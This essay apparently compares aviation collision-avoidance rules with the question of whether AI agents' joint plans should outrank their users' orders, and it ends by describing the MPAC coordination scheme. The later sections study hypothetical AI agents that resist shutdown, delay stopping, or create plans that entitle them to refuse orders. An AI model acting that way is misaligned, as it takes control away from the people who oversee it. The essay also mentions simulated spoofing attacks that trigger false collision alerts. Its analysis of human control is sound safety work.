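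The figures are less reassuring for reversals. The same autopilot limits apply, although TCAS II is designed for a quicker and firmer response to reversals, at 0.35 g. A pilot who responds that way needs about seven seconds to turn a 1,500 ft/min climb into an equal descent, while an autopilot at the slowest permitted settings would need 11 to 13. Real autopilots may well be faster than the limits require, and pilots may not respond promptly, but a regulator should ask for measurements of reversals in particular.

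Even without them, the argument for the autopilot is strong. It can fly the RA without the risk that a pilot will mishear it, look for the other aircraft or listen to the controller instead. ICAO therefore urges Airbus operators in its advisory to use the function as much as possible.

A crew can disconnect the autopilot at any time, and IATA and EUROCONTROL say that it must do so if the aircraft is not holding the required vertical speed. Pilots are therefore meant to judge whether the autopilot is flying the RA properly, not whether the RA is a good idea. The equipment doesn't enforce that distinction, so a pilot who wants to obey the controller can still take over. But because the autopilot now follows the RA unless the pilot deliberately intervenes, a pilot who hesitates will comply by default.

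That advantage disappears if the crew is already flying by hand. The 747's captain at Yaizu had disconnected the autopilot before his RA sounded, and the Raytheon's pilot near Bern did so at the traffic advisory. For the automatic response to help in such cases, crews would have to learn to leave the autopilot on when many pilots instinctively want to take the controls.

Collision-avoidance equipment for large drones uses a different default. The remote pilot gets the first chance to respond to an alert, and the system manoeuvres by itself only if the pilot does nothing. The pilot can then end the manoeuvre. This protects against a distracted or slow pilot, but not against one who promptly does the opposite of the advised manoeuvre.

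## Setting the exceptions

A crew must follow a resolution advisory (RA) unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. That exception is broad, and a crew has about five seconds to decide whether it applies. Engineers and regulators have therefore settled the most predictable cases in advance by ranking the cockpit warnings and programming TCAS II to withhold RAs where following one could be dangerous.

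### Warnings that rank above an RA

Three airliner warnings rank above a resolution advisory (RA) from the collision-avoidance system. The ground-proximity system warns of terrain, the windshear system warns of sudden changes in wind that can force a low aircraft into the ground, and the stall warning sounds when the wings are close to losing lift.

A rule that gives machines precedence does not help when two machines give conflicting instructions. If an aircraft is approaching a ridge with traffic just above it, TCAS II may order a descent while the ground-proximity system calls "Pull up". Each instruction is right for the hazard it addresses, so the pilot needs to know beforehand which to obey.

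The ranking makes sense because the other aircraft may still move out of the way, but the ridge won't. The stall warning comes first because a stalled aircraft loses height and cannot fly any manoeuvre properly, so a crew that followed a climb RA into a stall would probably not avoid the other aircraft either.

The equipment itself gives ground-proximity and windshear warnings precedence over TCAS II alerts, so the crew hears one instruction instead of two. According to the training objectives ICAO circulated in 1997, TCAS II stops its spoken alerts and switches to traffic advisories (TAs) only while either warning is active.

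The switch also helps the other aircraft. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, includes an FAA table showing that TCAS II gives an ordinary RA, not a coordinated one, against an aircraft in TA-only mode. TCAS II can therefore choose whichever direction looks better. Withdrawing from the joint plan is better than staying in it without complying, because staying would restrict the other computer's choice. Some risk remains if both crews already have RAs, because a sudden pull-up may take one aircraft into the other's path before the second computer can reverse its RA.

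TCAS II also withholds climb RAs at heights and in configurations where the type of aircraft could not climb well enough. This spares pilots some of the doubt that affected the 747's captain at Yaizu.

### Limits near the ground

TCAS II withdraws its instructions in stages as an aircraft descends.

| Approximate height above ground | What stops below it |
|---|---|
| 1,450 ft | RAs to descend faster |
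| 1,100 ft | All descend RAs |
| 1,000 ft | All RAs |
| 500 ft | Spoken alerts, including "Traffic, traffic" |

Each limit is about 100 ft lower for a descending aircraft and 100 ft higher for a climbing one. An aircraft coming in to land therefore gets no RAs below 900 ft, and one taking off gets none until 1,100 ft. The gap keeps the system from switching on and off when an aircraft flies close to a limit.

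The limits on descend RAs prevent TCAS II from directing an aircraft towards the ground. The limit on all RAs exists because, in early trials of the technology, aircraft waiting on the ground to depart could trigger RAs in aircraft that were landing. The NTSB points out that modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes these nuisance alerts easier to prevent, but nobody adjusted the limits.

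The FAA and the airlines rejected collision-avoidance designs of the late 1960s and early 1970s partly because those systems would have produced so many nuisance alerts around busy airports that crews would have stopped believing them.

### The collision near Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, a regional jet operating as American Airlines Flight 5342 was about to land at Washington National Airport when it collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

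The helicopter crew had told the controller that they could see the jet, and the controller had let them keep their own distance from it. The NTSB concluded that the crew had probably mistaken another aircraft for the jet. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told them to pass behind the jet, but one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit button at that moment and the crew missed the instruction.

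The jet's TCAS II announced "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before the collision, when the jet was about 450 ft above the ground. The spoken alert would have been suppressed if the jet had been about 50 ft lower. The system could show the helicopter's position and relative height but not which way it was heading. It could not give a resolution advisory (RA) because RAs are inhibited below 900 ft, and the jet was well below that. The helicopter had no collision-avoidance system. The jet's pilots apparently saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

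An RA could have made a large difference. Between the traffic advisory and the collision, the jet was descending at roughly 540 ft/min. If it had received a climb RA 15 seconds before the collision and its crew had responded in the standard way, it would have been about 270 ft higher when the paths crossed. The airline had trained its crews to follow RAs even against a controller's instruction, and the NTSB thought this crew would probably have done so.

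Instead, the exception left the crew with the airline manual's usual rule against manoeuvring because of a TA alone. That rule is reasonable at greater heights, where an RA will follow if the danger grows. Below 900 ft no RA can follow, so the absence of one does not mean the aircraft is safe. The crew may not have known this. Investigators asked five of the airline's pilots about the limits, and only one correctly gave the height below which RAs stop.

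For the NTSB, Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with different equipment and limits. It ran each version at least 100 times, varying the errors in the tracking data, and counted near mid-air collisions (NMACs).

| Change from the equipment actually carried | Reduction in the risk of an NMAC |
|---|---|
| Jet's TCAS II gives RAs down to 300 ft | More than 65% |
| Jet has ACAS Xa, which gives RAs down to 300 ft | More than 90% |
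| Helicopter has a draft version of ACAS Xr, with the jet's limits unchanged | More than 50% |

ACAS Xr, a version of ACAS X for helicopters, is still in development. ACAS Xa would have given the jet's crew a traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier but no resolution advisory, because its present limits are the same as those of TCAS II.

These results show that the limit mattered in this encounter, but not that a lower limit would be better overall. The simulated pilots obeyed every RA, unlike many real pilots. More importantly, simulations of one near-collision cannot show how many unnecessary RAs a lower limit would cause during ordinary landings.

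The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to first evaluate whether ACAS Xa could safely give alerts at lower heights and, if so, to require the change on all aircraft that must carry TCAS. It also wanted ACAS X on new and existing aircraft, traffic symbols that show direction of travel, and spoken alerts that tell the crew where to look. The board treated the limits of the alerting systems as a contributing factor. The main causes it named included a helicopter route too close to a runway approach and too much reliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other.

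### Whether to lower the limit

In *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, Rorie and Sadler (2026) asked 12 airline and business-jet pilots about a proposal to give RAs down to 500 ft on approach and from 400 ft on departure. All 12 wanted the limits changed, provided that nuisance alerts did not rise sharply. Of the 11 who suggested a height for approaches, seven chose 500 ft. Some feared that too many unwanted alerts would reduce trust in the system, which would be "a disaster".

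The pilots also identified a problem with what happens when an exception takes effect. In one scenario, a landing aircraft gets a climb RA at 950 ft, just above the 900 ft limit. At a typical descent rate of 760 ft/min, it reaches the limit four seconds later, before a standard pilot would have begun to respond. The RA then disappears because the system is not permitted to give RAs below the limit, but its disappearance suggests that the danger has passed. The pilots recommended keeping an RA active once it has begun. They also thought the display did not make TA-only mode obvious enough.

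Support for a lower limit is less solid than the unanimous vote suggests. The researchers had presented the exercise as a response to the Washington collision, and every scenario involved a real threat. The pilots never had to abandon a landing because of an unnecessary alert, and the risk of that happening is the main argument for keeping the current limit.

US authorities had not settled the matter by autumn 2026. According to The Air Current, the FAA said it would update the standards for collision-avoidance systems and might revise the alert heights, but it did not commit to requiring ACAS X. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB*, reported that the NTSB in September judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable.

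The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS to H.R. 7613, the Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act* (2026) would give the FAA 180 days to weigh the benefits of different limits against hazards such as false or overlapping alerts. If the FAA found lower limits safe, it would have to work with the standards body to adopt them. Ryan (2026) reports in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* that the House and Senate still had competing bills in late July.

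### False RAs

A false RA responds to an aircraft that is not there or not at the position shown in the data. Crews may find it harder to deal with than a nuisance alert, because following a false RA can create a danger that did not exist before.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level, 1,000 ft apart vertically. The lower one has no TCAS, and a fault makes it report its altitude as 1,100 ft too high. The upper aircraft's TCAS therefore calculates that the lower aircraft is 100 ft above it and orders a descent. A standard response over 35 seconds would bring the upper aircraft down about 710 ft, leaving a true gap of 290 ft.

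Letting the controller cancel such an RA would seldom help, because the height on the controller's screen normally comes from the same transponder and would usually contain the same error. The controller could ask the other crew to read out their altimeter, but there is seldom time for that during an RA.

Interference can produce false RAs too. On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Washington National received RAs with no nearby aircraft to explain them. At a Senate hearing later that month, Senator Ted Cruz attributed them to counter-drone tests by the Secret Service and the Navy. The alerts came about a month after the collision, so crews at that airport had good reason to take them seriously.

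Attackers could also cause false RAs. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020) showed in simulation that an attacker could trigger them in ACAS X, but could not precisely control where the aircraft went. The resulting manoeuvres changed the aircraft's height by 590 ft on average. In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory about weaknesses in TCAS II, but thought they were unlikely to be exploited outside a laboratory.

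Smith and colleagues also describe a simulator study in which 30 pilots faced attacks on TCAS and other aircraft systems. The attacks led to missed approaches, avoidance manoeuvres and diversions, and made pilots trust the affected systems less. Crews who thought that TCAS was malfunctioning were likely to switch it to TA-only mode or to standby.

Switching to TA-only is a defensible response to repeated false RAs. The aircraft no longer generates RAs for its crew, but other aircraft can still detect it and choose their manoeuvres freely. Standby is worse because on some control panels it also restricts the transponder's replies, which may hide the aircraft from other aircraft's collision-avoidance systems.

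An exception for false alerts can still defeat its purpose, since an attacker may be trying to make crews turn the system off. A careful rule would therefore not allow a crew to reject the first unexplained RA. It might allow TA-only mode after several RAs, once the crew was clear of the latest one and the controller had found no traffic to explain them. The crew would report the change, then restore full operation after leaving the area.

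### Aircraft without TCAS

The protection TCAS II gives a crew depends on the other aircraft's equipment. If that aircraft has no TCAS, the system cannot coordinate avoidance maneuvers with it.

| Other aircraft | Alerts available to a crew with TCAS II |
|---|---|
| No working transponder | None |
| Transponder that does not report height | TA |
| Transponder that reports height | TA and RA |
| TCAS II in TA-only mode | TA and RA |
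| TCAS II fully on | TA and coordinated RA |

When the other aircraft has no TCAS, a crew that departs from its RA gives up its own protection but does not disrupt a maneuver coordinated with the other crew. The controller may also be able to help by moving the other aircraft, since its pilot has no RA to follow.

Departing from the RA does less harm to coordination when the other aircraft has no TCAS, but the crew usually cannot tell whether it does. Designers could show this on the traffic display, since the computer needs the information to coordinate. Even then, the smaller harm to coordination would not alone justify a departure, because the crew's own RA would remain the only instruction calculated from continuous measurements of both aircraft, and following it removed most of the risk in the simulations of encounters with unequipped aircraft.

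After a resolution advisory (RA), someone should tell the pilot of the other aircraft. Aircraft around Washington National received about 15 RAs a month between April 2023 and March 2025, and helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft had triggered some of them. One operator changed its procedures when it found out. The NTSB recommended that the FAA notify everyone involved in such events while the data are still available.

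### Writing an exception

An exception works best when it depends on something a crew can observe within seconds. The crew only has to hear a ground-proximity warning, but to apply an exception such as "unless the controller has better information", they would have to find out what the controller knows. Seeing the other aircraft is a borderline case because the crew may be looking at the wrong one, as the helicopter crew near Washington probably was.

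| Proposed reason not to follow an RA | Can the crew confirm it in seconds? | What the crew should do instead |
|---|---|---|
| A stall, windshear or ground-proximity warning | Yes | Follow that warning |
| The aircraft cannot climb any further | Usually | Level off; do not descend |
| The crew thinks it can see the other aircraft | Not reliably | Follow the RA and keep looking |
| The controller gives a contrary order | The order, but not the reason for it | Follow the RA and reply "Unable, TCAS RA" |
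| The crew suspects a false alert | Rarely | Follow the RA and report the suspicion afterwards |

The rule must also state what to do instead. The low-altitude limit meets the first test, because a crew can read its height from an instrument. But it removed the RA without giving the jet's crew another way to respond to a traffic advisory (TA) that was getting worse. Regulators could let crews abandon the landing and climb if a TA persists below the limit. Climbing would have taken the jet away from the helicopter, but it could take another aircraft towards traffic above. Before adopting this rule, regulators would need to know how often TAs persist during normal landings.

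An exception should leave the ban on opposite manoeuvres in force where possible, but sometimes it can't. A crew that has a descend RA and then hears "Pull up" has to climb, and the equipment cancels the RA to remove the contradiction.

Every exception also adds a check before crews act. If the check takes three seconds, a crew responding at 1,500 ft/min loses 75 ft of separation. With 35 seconds to go, a prompt crew in level flight would gain about 710 ft, so the delay loses about a tenth of that. With 15 seconds to go, as happens at low altitude, a prompt crew would gain only about 210 ft, and the delay loses more than a third. Hesitation therefore takes away the largest share of separation near the ground, where a crew is also most likely to have a good reason for an exception.

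Crews may also apply an exception wrongly. If an exception is justified in one RA out of 1,000 but leads crews to reject one sound RA in every 100, they will wrongly reject about ten RAs for each one they rightly reject. The exception could still be worthwhile if the justified case would otherwise end in a crash and most of the wrong rejections were harmless, but whoever writes the exception should have to show that.

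When the equipment applies the exception, pilots hesitate much less because they never receive the instruction they would have to reject. They do need to know that the exception is in force. If a clear announcement had said that RAs were no longer available, the jet's crew near Washington would have known not to wait for one, although at 450 ft, at night and in a turn, they would have had little attention to spare for it.

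## Choosing whose command prevails over AI agents

Aviation ranks a resolution advisory (RA) above a controller's order. Whether the joint plans of AI agents should likewise rank above their users' orders depends on how many of the reasons for the aviation rule also apply to AI agents.

Three examples help to test this. Alice's and Bob's coding agents have agreed that one will rename a function and the other will update every place that uses it. Two agents at an internet company are emptying a data centre for repairs, one by starting extra servers at a second site and the other by moving users there. At an investment firm, one agent is buying 10,000 shares of a company on one exchange while another sells 10,000 on a second exchange, where the price is slightly higher.

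| Premise behind the aviation rule | Writing code | Running infrastructure | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person may not know the joint plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The machines have fresher data | Rarely | Usually | Usually |
| Only seconds remain | No | Sometimes | Often |
| The task is narrow and engineers have tested the system for it | No | For some routine steps | For simple programs |
| The action is brief and people then resume control | Rarely | Sometimes | The trade is brief, but its effects last |
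| Overriding one party is worse than overriding none | If the parts depend on each other | If the parts depend on each other | If the trades offset each other |

### How far the reasons carry over

People who direct AI agents will often not know the joint plan. Alice, for example, may never see the messages between her agent and Bob's. In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) note that people who only watch an automated system lose track of what it is doing, then respond slowly or wrongly when it fails, and they expect this to get worse as systems take on a wider range of tasks. But Alice's ignorance is much easier to fix than a controller's. A controller may wait half a minute for a crew to report an RA, whereas an agent could tell Alice almost at once that Bob's work depends on the new name and ask whether she still wants the old one. If she then repeats the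 order, her ignorance is no longer a reason to overrule her.

Machines usually have fresher data than people when prices or server loads change every second. In coding, the user often has the important new information. Alice may have just learned that a customer's software relies on the old function name, which neither agent could have found in the files. TCAS II never needs this kind of information because the goal of avoiding a collision doesn't change.

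The time left to act varies widely. *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years* (Boy, 2020) sorts aircraft automation into four loops by response time. Flight control takes about half a second, guidance 15 seconds, navigation a minute and air traffic management ten minutes. A resolution advisory (RA), with 15 to 35 seconds remaining, is closest to the guidance loop, while a controller mostly works in the air traffic management loop. The Zurich controller's late order was in effect an attempt to correct a problem in a fast loop through the slowest one.

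AI agents vary at least as widely in how much time they leave for a person to intervene. A trading agent may complete an order in milliseconds, while a coding agent's changes can wait hours for review. One system can also combine fast and slow decisions. For example, a person at an investment firm could decide each morning how many shares the firm may hold and leave the individual orders to agents. The firm would then need machine precedence, if at all, only for those orders.

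The comparison is weakest on testing. TCAS II chooses among a handful of vertical instructions, and engineers have run it through millions of simulated encounters. A general-purpose AI agent chooses among far more actions than anyone could list. Tsamados and colleagues count unpredictability, invented information and vulnerability to planted instructions among the weaknesses of the large models these agents run on. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Some of the software around an agent is still simple enough to test to the aviation standard, such as a program that blocks any trade above a fixed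 size.

A resolution advisory (RA) is also brief, ending when the crew hears "clear of conflict" and returns to its clearance. A coding agent's work may go on for days without a comparable endpoint, and other people will build on its changes. Even a trade that takes a second can leave the firm holding shares for weeks. If agents could resist orders for as long as they had a joint plan, they could resist indefinitely by making new plans. Any period of machine precedence therefore needs an expiry time.

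Whose command prevails matters most when the agents' task is to develop AI. In a transcript published by Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the British Prime Minister reads to a parliamentary committee from a letter by the AI Security Institute. According to the letter, AI companies already use AI to build their next models, and it is "highly uncertain" how far this will go. Giving precedence to agents doing that work would be very different from letting an aircraft's collision-avoidance system direct a half-minute climb, because the people who were supposed to resume control might face a different and more capable system.

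The last premise, that overriding one party is worse than overriding none, depends on how the agents' actions combine. Suppose each of the internet company's sites serves 500 requests a second, and the second site can handle 600. The plan is to add capacity for another 500 there before moving the first site's users to it. If a manager who wants to save money tells the first agent not to start the servers, and the other agent moves the users anyway, the second site will receive 400 more requests a second than it can handle, which is much worse than if the manager had left the plan alone.

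Suppose ten agents are sending customers refunds by mistake. Stopping one prevents about a tenth of the losses, so it is worth doing even if the other nine are still running. A partial override is useful when each agent adds to the harm separately, as here, but dangerous when the agents' actions complement each other.

The term "separable", which Boy borrows from physiology, fits this difference. An organ is separable if surgeons can take it out, work on it and put it back without killing the patient. Boy uses the term to ask which parts of an aerospace system engineers can design and test separately, and it is just as useful for overrides. The refund agents are separable from one another, but the agent that starts the servers is not separable from the one that moves the users.

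### A human order given in advance

The aviation rule can be read as ranking one human command above another. People at ICAO wrote the rule, states adopted it, and a pilot normally carries it out. When a crew follows an RA against a controller, an order that people gave years earlier, with time to compare cases, prevails over one that the controller gave in a hurry. On this reading, aviation offers no precedent for a machine with authority of its own. The rule is often described as machines outranking people, and Boy writes that TCAS moved authority "from the ground to the aircraft, and from humans to machines". Boy is right about the move to the aircraft, but the move to machines needs qualifying for these reasons.

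An old ten-level scale of automation, which Tsamados and colleagues reproduce, supports this reading. It runs from a person doing the whole job to a computer that decides even whether to tell anyone what it did. At level three, the computer suggests one option, "which human need not follow". On its own, TCAS II fits that description fairly well. ICAO removed most of the pilot's freedom by changing the rule rather than the machine.

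A machine's choice does not become a human command just because all software carries out decisions that people made earlier. If it did, Alice's order to her agent would always compete with the earlier human decision to build and launch it, and the distinction between machine choices and human commands would be useless.

The reply fails because ICAO's members could foresee more than a person instructing an AI agent can. They knew that a resolution advisory could only be one of a few vertical instructions. A person who tells an agent to fix a security bug does not know which files it will change or what it will promise other agents. Advance approval counts for less when the person giving it can predict less. An advance rule for AI agents would therefore have to name the actions it protects, such as keeping the new servers running while users are being moved, and could not sensibly protect whatever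 the agents agree on.

The rule-maker also needs authority over everyone the rule binds. States could impose ICAO's procedure on both crews. Alice and Bob have no common superior, so a rule that lets their agents' plan outrank Alice's later order needs her consent as well as Bob's. If they had the same employer, it could consent for both.

Finally, someone has to be responsible for the result. Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, addressed this in a talk reported by Aerospace America (2026). Under US rules, the pilot-in-command can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but remains responsible for the flight. A machine-first rule suspends the power to take authority back, if only briefly. Aviation accounts for this by relieving the controller of responsibility for separation while a crew follows its RA. A rule that blocked Alice's order and still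 held her responsible for the outcome would be unfair and would give her a strong reason to get round it.

### Stopping or steering, one agent or all of them

"Override" can mean stopping an agent or redirecting it, and either command can apply to one agent or to the whole group. The table below shows how much these differences matter in the Überlingen case, under the same assumptions as before, with 36 seconds available and standard responses by any crew that manoeuvres.

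| Override | What the aircraft do | Vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tupolev climbs, Boeing descends | 1,470 ft |
| Stop one | Tupolev stays level, Boeing descends | 735 ft |
| Steer one | Both descend | 0 ft |
| Stop both | Both stay level | 0 ft |
| Steer both | Tupolev descends, Boeing climbs | 1,470 ft |

Steering one crew cancels out the other's manoeuvre, while stopping one removes only its own contribution. Steering both works as well as the original plan if the two orders are compatible and both crews receive and obey them in time. That would have been difficult in the last half-minute before the Überlingen collision, but it is often feasible for software.

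Stopping both aircraft's avoidance manoeuvres has the same result as steering one aircraft, but for a different reason. The crews no longer work against each other, but they are back on the collision course they were on before the computers intervened. Most software doesn't have this problem. If Alice's and Bob's agents both halt, the half-finished changes sit in a file and the old program keeps running. The lesson of Überlingen concerns agents that continue a plan after one of them has left it, so it applies most to steering a single agent and hardly at all to stopping the whole group. Any objection to stopping the group concerns the state the agents are left in.

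Who gives the command also matters. Alice, unlike the Zurich controller, cannot steer both parties even if she knows the whole plan. But someone who cannot steer a group could still be allowed to stop it, just as train passengers can pull the emergency brake although none of them may drive. Similarly, any principal whose agent belongs to a group might have the right to halt the whole group, while only someone with authority over every member could give it a new plan. However, a rival could halt shared work out of spite or to gain time. Colleagues can probably tolerate that risk, but competing teams that share a computing cluster might want to limit how long one team's halt can last before someone neutral reviews it.

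### When stopping is unsafe

Suppose the investment firm's first agent has bought 6,000 shares and the second has sold 4,000 when a manager becomes worried. If both agents stop, the firm is left with 2,000 shares not matched by a sale, and a $2 fall in the price would cost it $4,000. If the manager stops only the selling agent, the buying agent continues until it has bought 10,000 shares. That leaves 6,000 unmatched, and the same fall would cost $12,000. The manager would do best to stop the buying agent at once and let the selling agent sell 2,000 more, but has to know the plan to give that order.

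Designers can make stopping safer by choosing the order of the steps. If the internet company's agents start all the extra servers before they move any users, a halt at any later point leaves both sites with enough capacity. If they move the users first, a halt can leave one site overloaded. Every intermediate state of a plan is worth checking this way before the agents start, since nobody can predict when the order to stop will come.

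Some processes are unsafe to stop partway, so an agent needs a little time to finish or undo what it has begun. But an agent that may delay a stop until stopping is safe could keep finding reasons to delay. A fixed time limit mostly prevents this. Trading agents, for example, might have 60 seconds to match their positions, after which the stop takes effect whatever they report and the firm accepts the loss. Where the loss would be unacceptable, as in running a hospital's power supply, stopping the agents should hand the equipment over to simpler controls that people have already tested.

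### The case for letting people always prevail

Several recent statements of principle put human commands first. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document about human control of superintelligence, meant to guide the models the company develops from 2027. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. The two prohibitions support each other, since a person who cannot see an agent's reasoning will have difficulty judging when to shut it down.

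A ban on resisting shutdown fits easily with the aviation evidence because the ban mainly concerns stopping. It would still need to specify whether an agent that spends a minute matching its trades is resisting, and whether shutting down one member of a group should also halt the others.

Andy Burnham, the British Prime Minister, took a similar position on 30 November 2026. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives his core principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants international agreement on four safeguards, the first of which is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The principle leaves open which humans should step in when two of them disagree, and whether a limit that people set in advance counts as control, though it would be unfair to expect a political principle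 to be as detailed as a precedence rule. ICAO's rule would arguably satisfy the principle, because people wrote the rule and can repeal it.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires designers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible during use. As appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. The safe-state requirement directly addresses the investment firm's problem. Under the article, overseers should also understand the system's limits and watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much. However, the article focuses on one system and its overseers, and gives little guidance on an order that is right for that system but wrong for the group it belongs to.

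The best reason for these positions is that nobody can yet show that general-purpose agents deserve precedence. People also notice things that designers left out. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, by NASA researchers Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, cites a study of major incidents in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of the incidents, and over 45% of those cases had no checklist or set procedure for the fault, so crews handled a malfunction without written instructions in roughly a quarter of all the incidents. The study covers only incidents that ended well, so it makes pilots look better than they are on average, but it shows that they can rescue a situation that designers did not foresee.

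### Machine precedence within tested limits

Someone who accepts all this can still want machines to prevail in a few defined situations. The internet company's software might refuse any order to shut down the second site's servers during the first five minutes after users begin moving there. This refusal covers one specific action, can be tested by engineers, and ends on its own. A person can still abandon the move with a command that brings the users back first. Aviation does something similar, and the approach seems reasonable wherever an order could take effect before anyone had time to consider its consequences.

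Narrow limits tend to widen. Tsamados and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which people who seldom intervene lose their skill and become complacent, their next intervention goes badly, and the organisation decides to automate more. A company that protected its servers for five minutes might later protect them for an hour, citing the mistakes of managers who were out of practice. To guard against this, the company could require fresh evidence for each extension and have staff practise the decisions they would face if the automation failed.

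### Sharing authority

Other researchers think that who outranks whom is the wrong question to start with. Boy directed PAUSA, a French research project on distributing authority in aviation that studied the Überlingen collision in detail. The project focused on how people and machines divide functions, delegate tasks, pass information and keep a common frame of reference. It produced the metaphor of an army turning into an orchestra. In an army, orders pass down a chain of command, whereas musicians each play their own part from a common score. The two computers over Überlingen were working from a shared plan that the controller had never seen.

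The metaphor is less helpful when a disagreement arises mid-performance. Boy acknowledges a related difficulty in air traffic management, where detailed planning makes it harder to respond flexibly to unexpected events. A common score makes conflicting orders rarer, but when orders do conflict, the musicians still need to know whether to follow the score or the conductor.

In Pritchett's view, aviation treats automation as an independent actor that "grabs the controls" while the human watches for rare failures, which people do badly. She wants automation to announce what it is doing and why, and to ask for help when it nears its limits. Neogi and colleagues point out that the report writers usually cite for the claim that people are bad monitors found only that people are poor *passive* monitors. Someone with an active part in the work may monitor it well. If so, letting Alice make a few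 real decisions during the agents' work would give her more control than a screen of messages and a stop button.

Tsamados and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI. In traditional supervision, a person plans the task, instructs the machine, watches it and occasionally intervenes. But people now instruct AI models in ordinary language throughout a task, so planning, instructing and intervening overlap. They therefore prefer to treat control as something that people and machines produce jointly. This describes work with a coding agent well, but it is less useful to a designer who must decide what happens when the joint effort breaks down with ten seconds left. Their examples also come mainly from defence, where the people involved, unlike Alice and Bob, usually share a chain of command.

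### If the agents' goals are wrong

The most serious objection to copying the aviation rule is that an AI agent may learn to pursue something its principals do not want, because developers train agents instead of specifying their aims line by line. TCAS II can be wrong about where another aircraft is, or choose badly because of a fault in its logic, but it has no aim beyond the separation that its engineers specified. It can't decide to prolong an encounter so that pilots have to keep obeying it. An AI agent with bad aims could refuse an order on the grounds that other agents were relying on it. A well-behaved agent might give the same reason, and Alice would have trouble telling them apart. Agents with bad aims could even create the joint plan that entitled them to refuse, in which case machine precedence would protect the plans that people most needed to stop.

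This is a strong argument against giving general-purpose agents any broad right to refuse, but it does not make every override safe. Suppose one agent is copying a clinic's patient records to a new computer while another deletes the originals on a fixed schedule. A staff member suspects, perhaps with good reason, that the first agent is leaking the records and orders it to stop. The second agent keeps deleting, so the clinic loses the records it has not yet copied, even though the order was meant to protect them.

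Halting both agents would have dealt with the suspected leak and kept the remaining originals. Doubts about the agents' goals are therefore a reason to make it very easy to stop a whole group, but they add little to the case for steering one member without telling the rest. Stopping the group also requires less judgement about which agents to trust. A person who suspects one agent may have picked the wrong one, or more than one may be at fault. Even if the suspicion is right, a new instruction to an untrustworthy agent may achieve little.

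The hardest case is a group of agents that people distrust but cannot safely stop, such as agents that balance a power grid from second to second. Letting them continue gives them more time to do harm, while halting them may black out a city. No precedence rule resolves this situation once it arises, so the operator has to prevent it by keeping a simpler control system ready to take over and by not giving agents a task until someone has shown that people can take it back.

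## Building human override into groups of AI agents

When a person stops one agent in a group, the group needs a rule for what the other agents do. The following invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter.

An internet company has two sites. Each can serve 1,000 requests a second and receives 400. Site 1 needs repairs, so one agent is moving its users to site 2 while another shuts down its servers. Halfway through, site 1 still receives 200 requests a second and has capacity for 500. An engineer who does not know about the second agent sees error messages from site 2 and tells the first agent to stop.

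If each agent obeys only the orders it receives, the second agent carries on until site 1 is off. The 200 requests a second that still go there fail, although site 2 has room for them. If the agents finish the joint plan despite the order, site 2 receives all 800 requests a second and can serve them, provided the error messages were harmless. If instead a fault has halved site 2's capacity to 500, finishing the plan loses 300 requests a second. Under a third rule, both agents stop and return to the last safe state, in which each site serves its own users.

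| Rule | Capacity left if site 2 is sound | Requests served | Capacity left if site 2 is faulty | Requests served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey per agent | 1,000 | 600 of 800 | 500 | 500 of 800 |
| Finish the joint plan | 1,000 | 800 of 800 | 500 | 500 of 800 |
| Freeze the group and go back | 2,000 | 800 of 800 | 1,500 | 800 of 800 |

The freeze does best partly because the company can still move users back to site 1. When the agents stop, site 1 can handle 500 requests a second and needs to handle only 400, so its users can return at once. If the agents had stopped later, the company would have had to restart servers first. If water were leaking into site 1, the old state would no longer be safe. Someone therefore has to define the safe state for each plan and check, as the work goes on, that the company can still return to it.

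### MPAC: declaring plans before acting

Qian and colleagues propose a scheme called MPAC for agents like Alice's and Bob's. An agent declares its intent in advance, giving its goal, its priority, an expiry time and its scope, meaning the files or other resources it will touch.

A coordinating program compares the scopes. If two overlap, it sends both agents a conflict report with fixed fields for the kind of conflict, its severity and the parties involved. Each agent replies that it has seen, accepts or disputes the report. The owners of the work can settle the matter themselves, or either side can escalate it to a named arbiter. After an escalation, only the arbiter or the person who received the escalation may rule. The coordinating program rejects rulings from anyone else, and an agent cannot appoint itself arbiter.

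If nobody rules on a dispute by a set time, the program freezes the disputed files, while work on other files continues. The freeze applies whichever declaration an agent cites, so an agent cannot avoid it by leaving out a reference number.

MPAC has two modes, and a group must choose one at the start. In pre-commit mode, an agent proposes a change and waits for authorisation before making it. In post-commit mode, it makes the change first and then reports it. Suppose Alice's agent plans to rename a function, and she orders it to keep the old name. In pre-commit mode, the proposal lapses if her order arrives before the authorisation. In post-commit mode, the new name may already be in the shared code, in which case somebody has to write a second change to undo the first. Qian and colleagues have not yet specified how such reversals should work. They recommend pre-commit mode between organisations,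 although it makes agents wait before every change.

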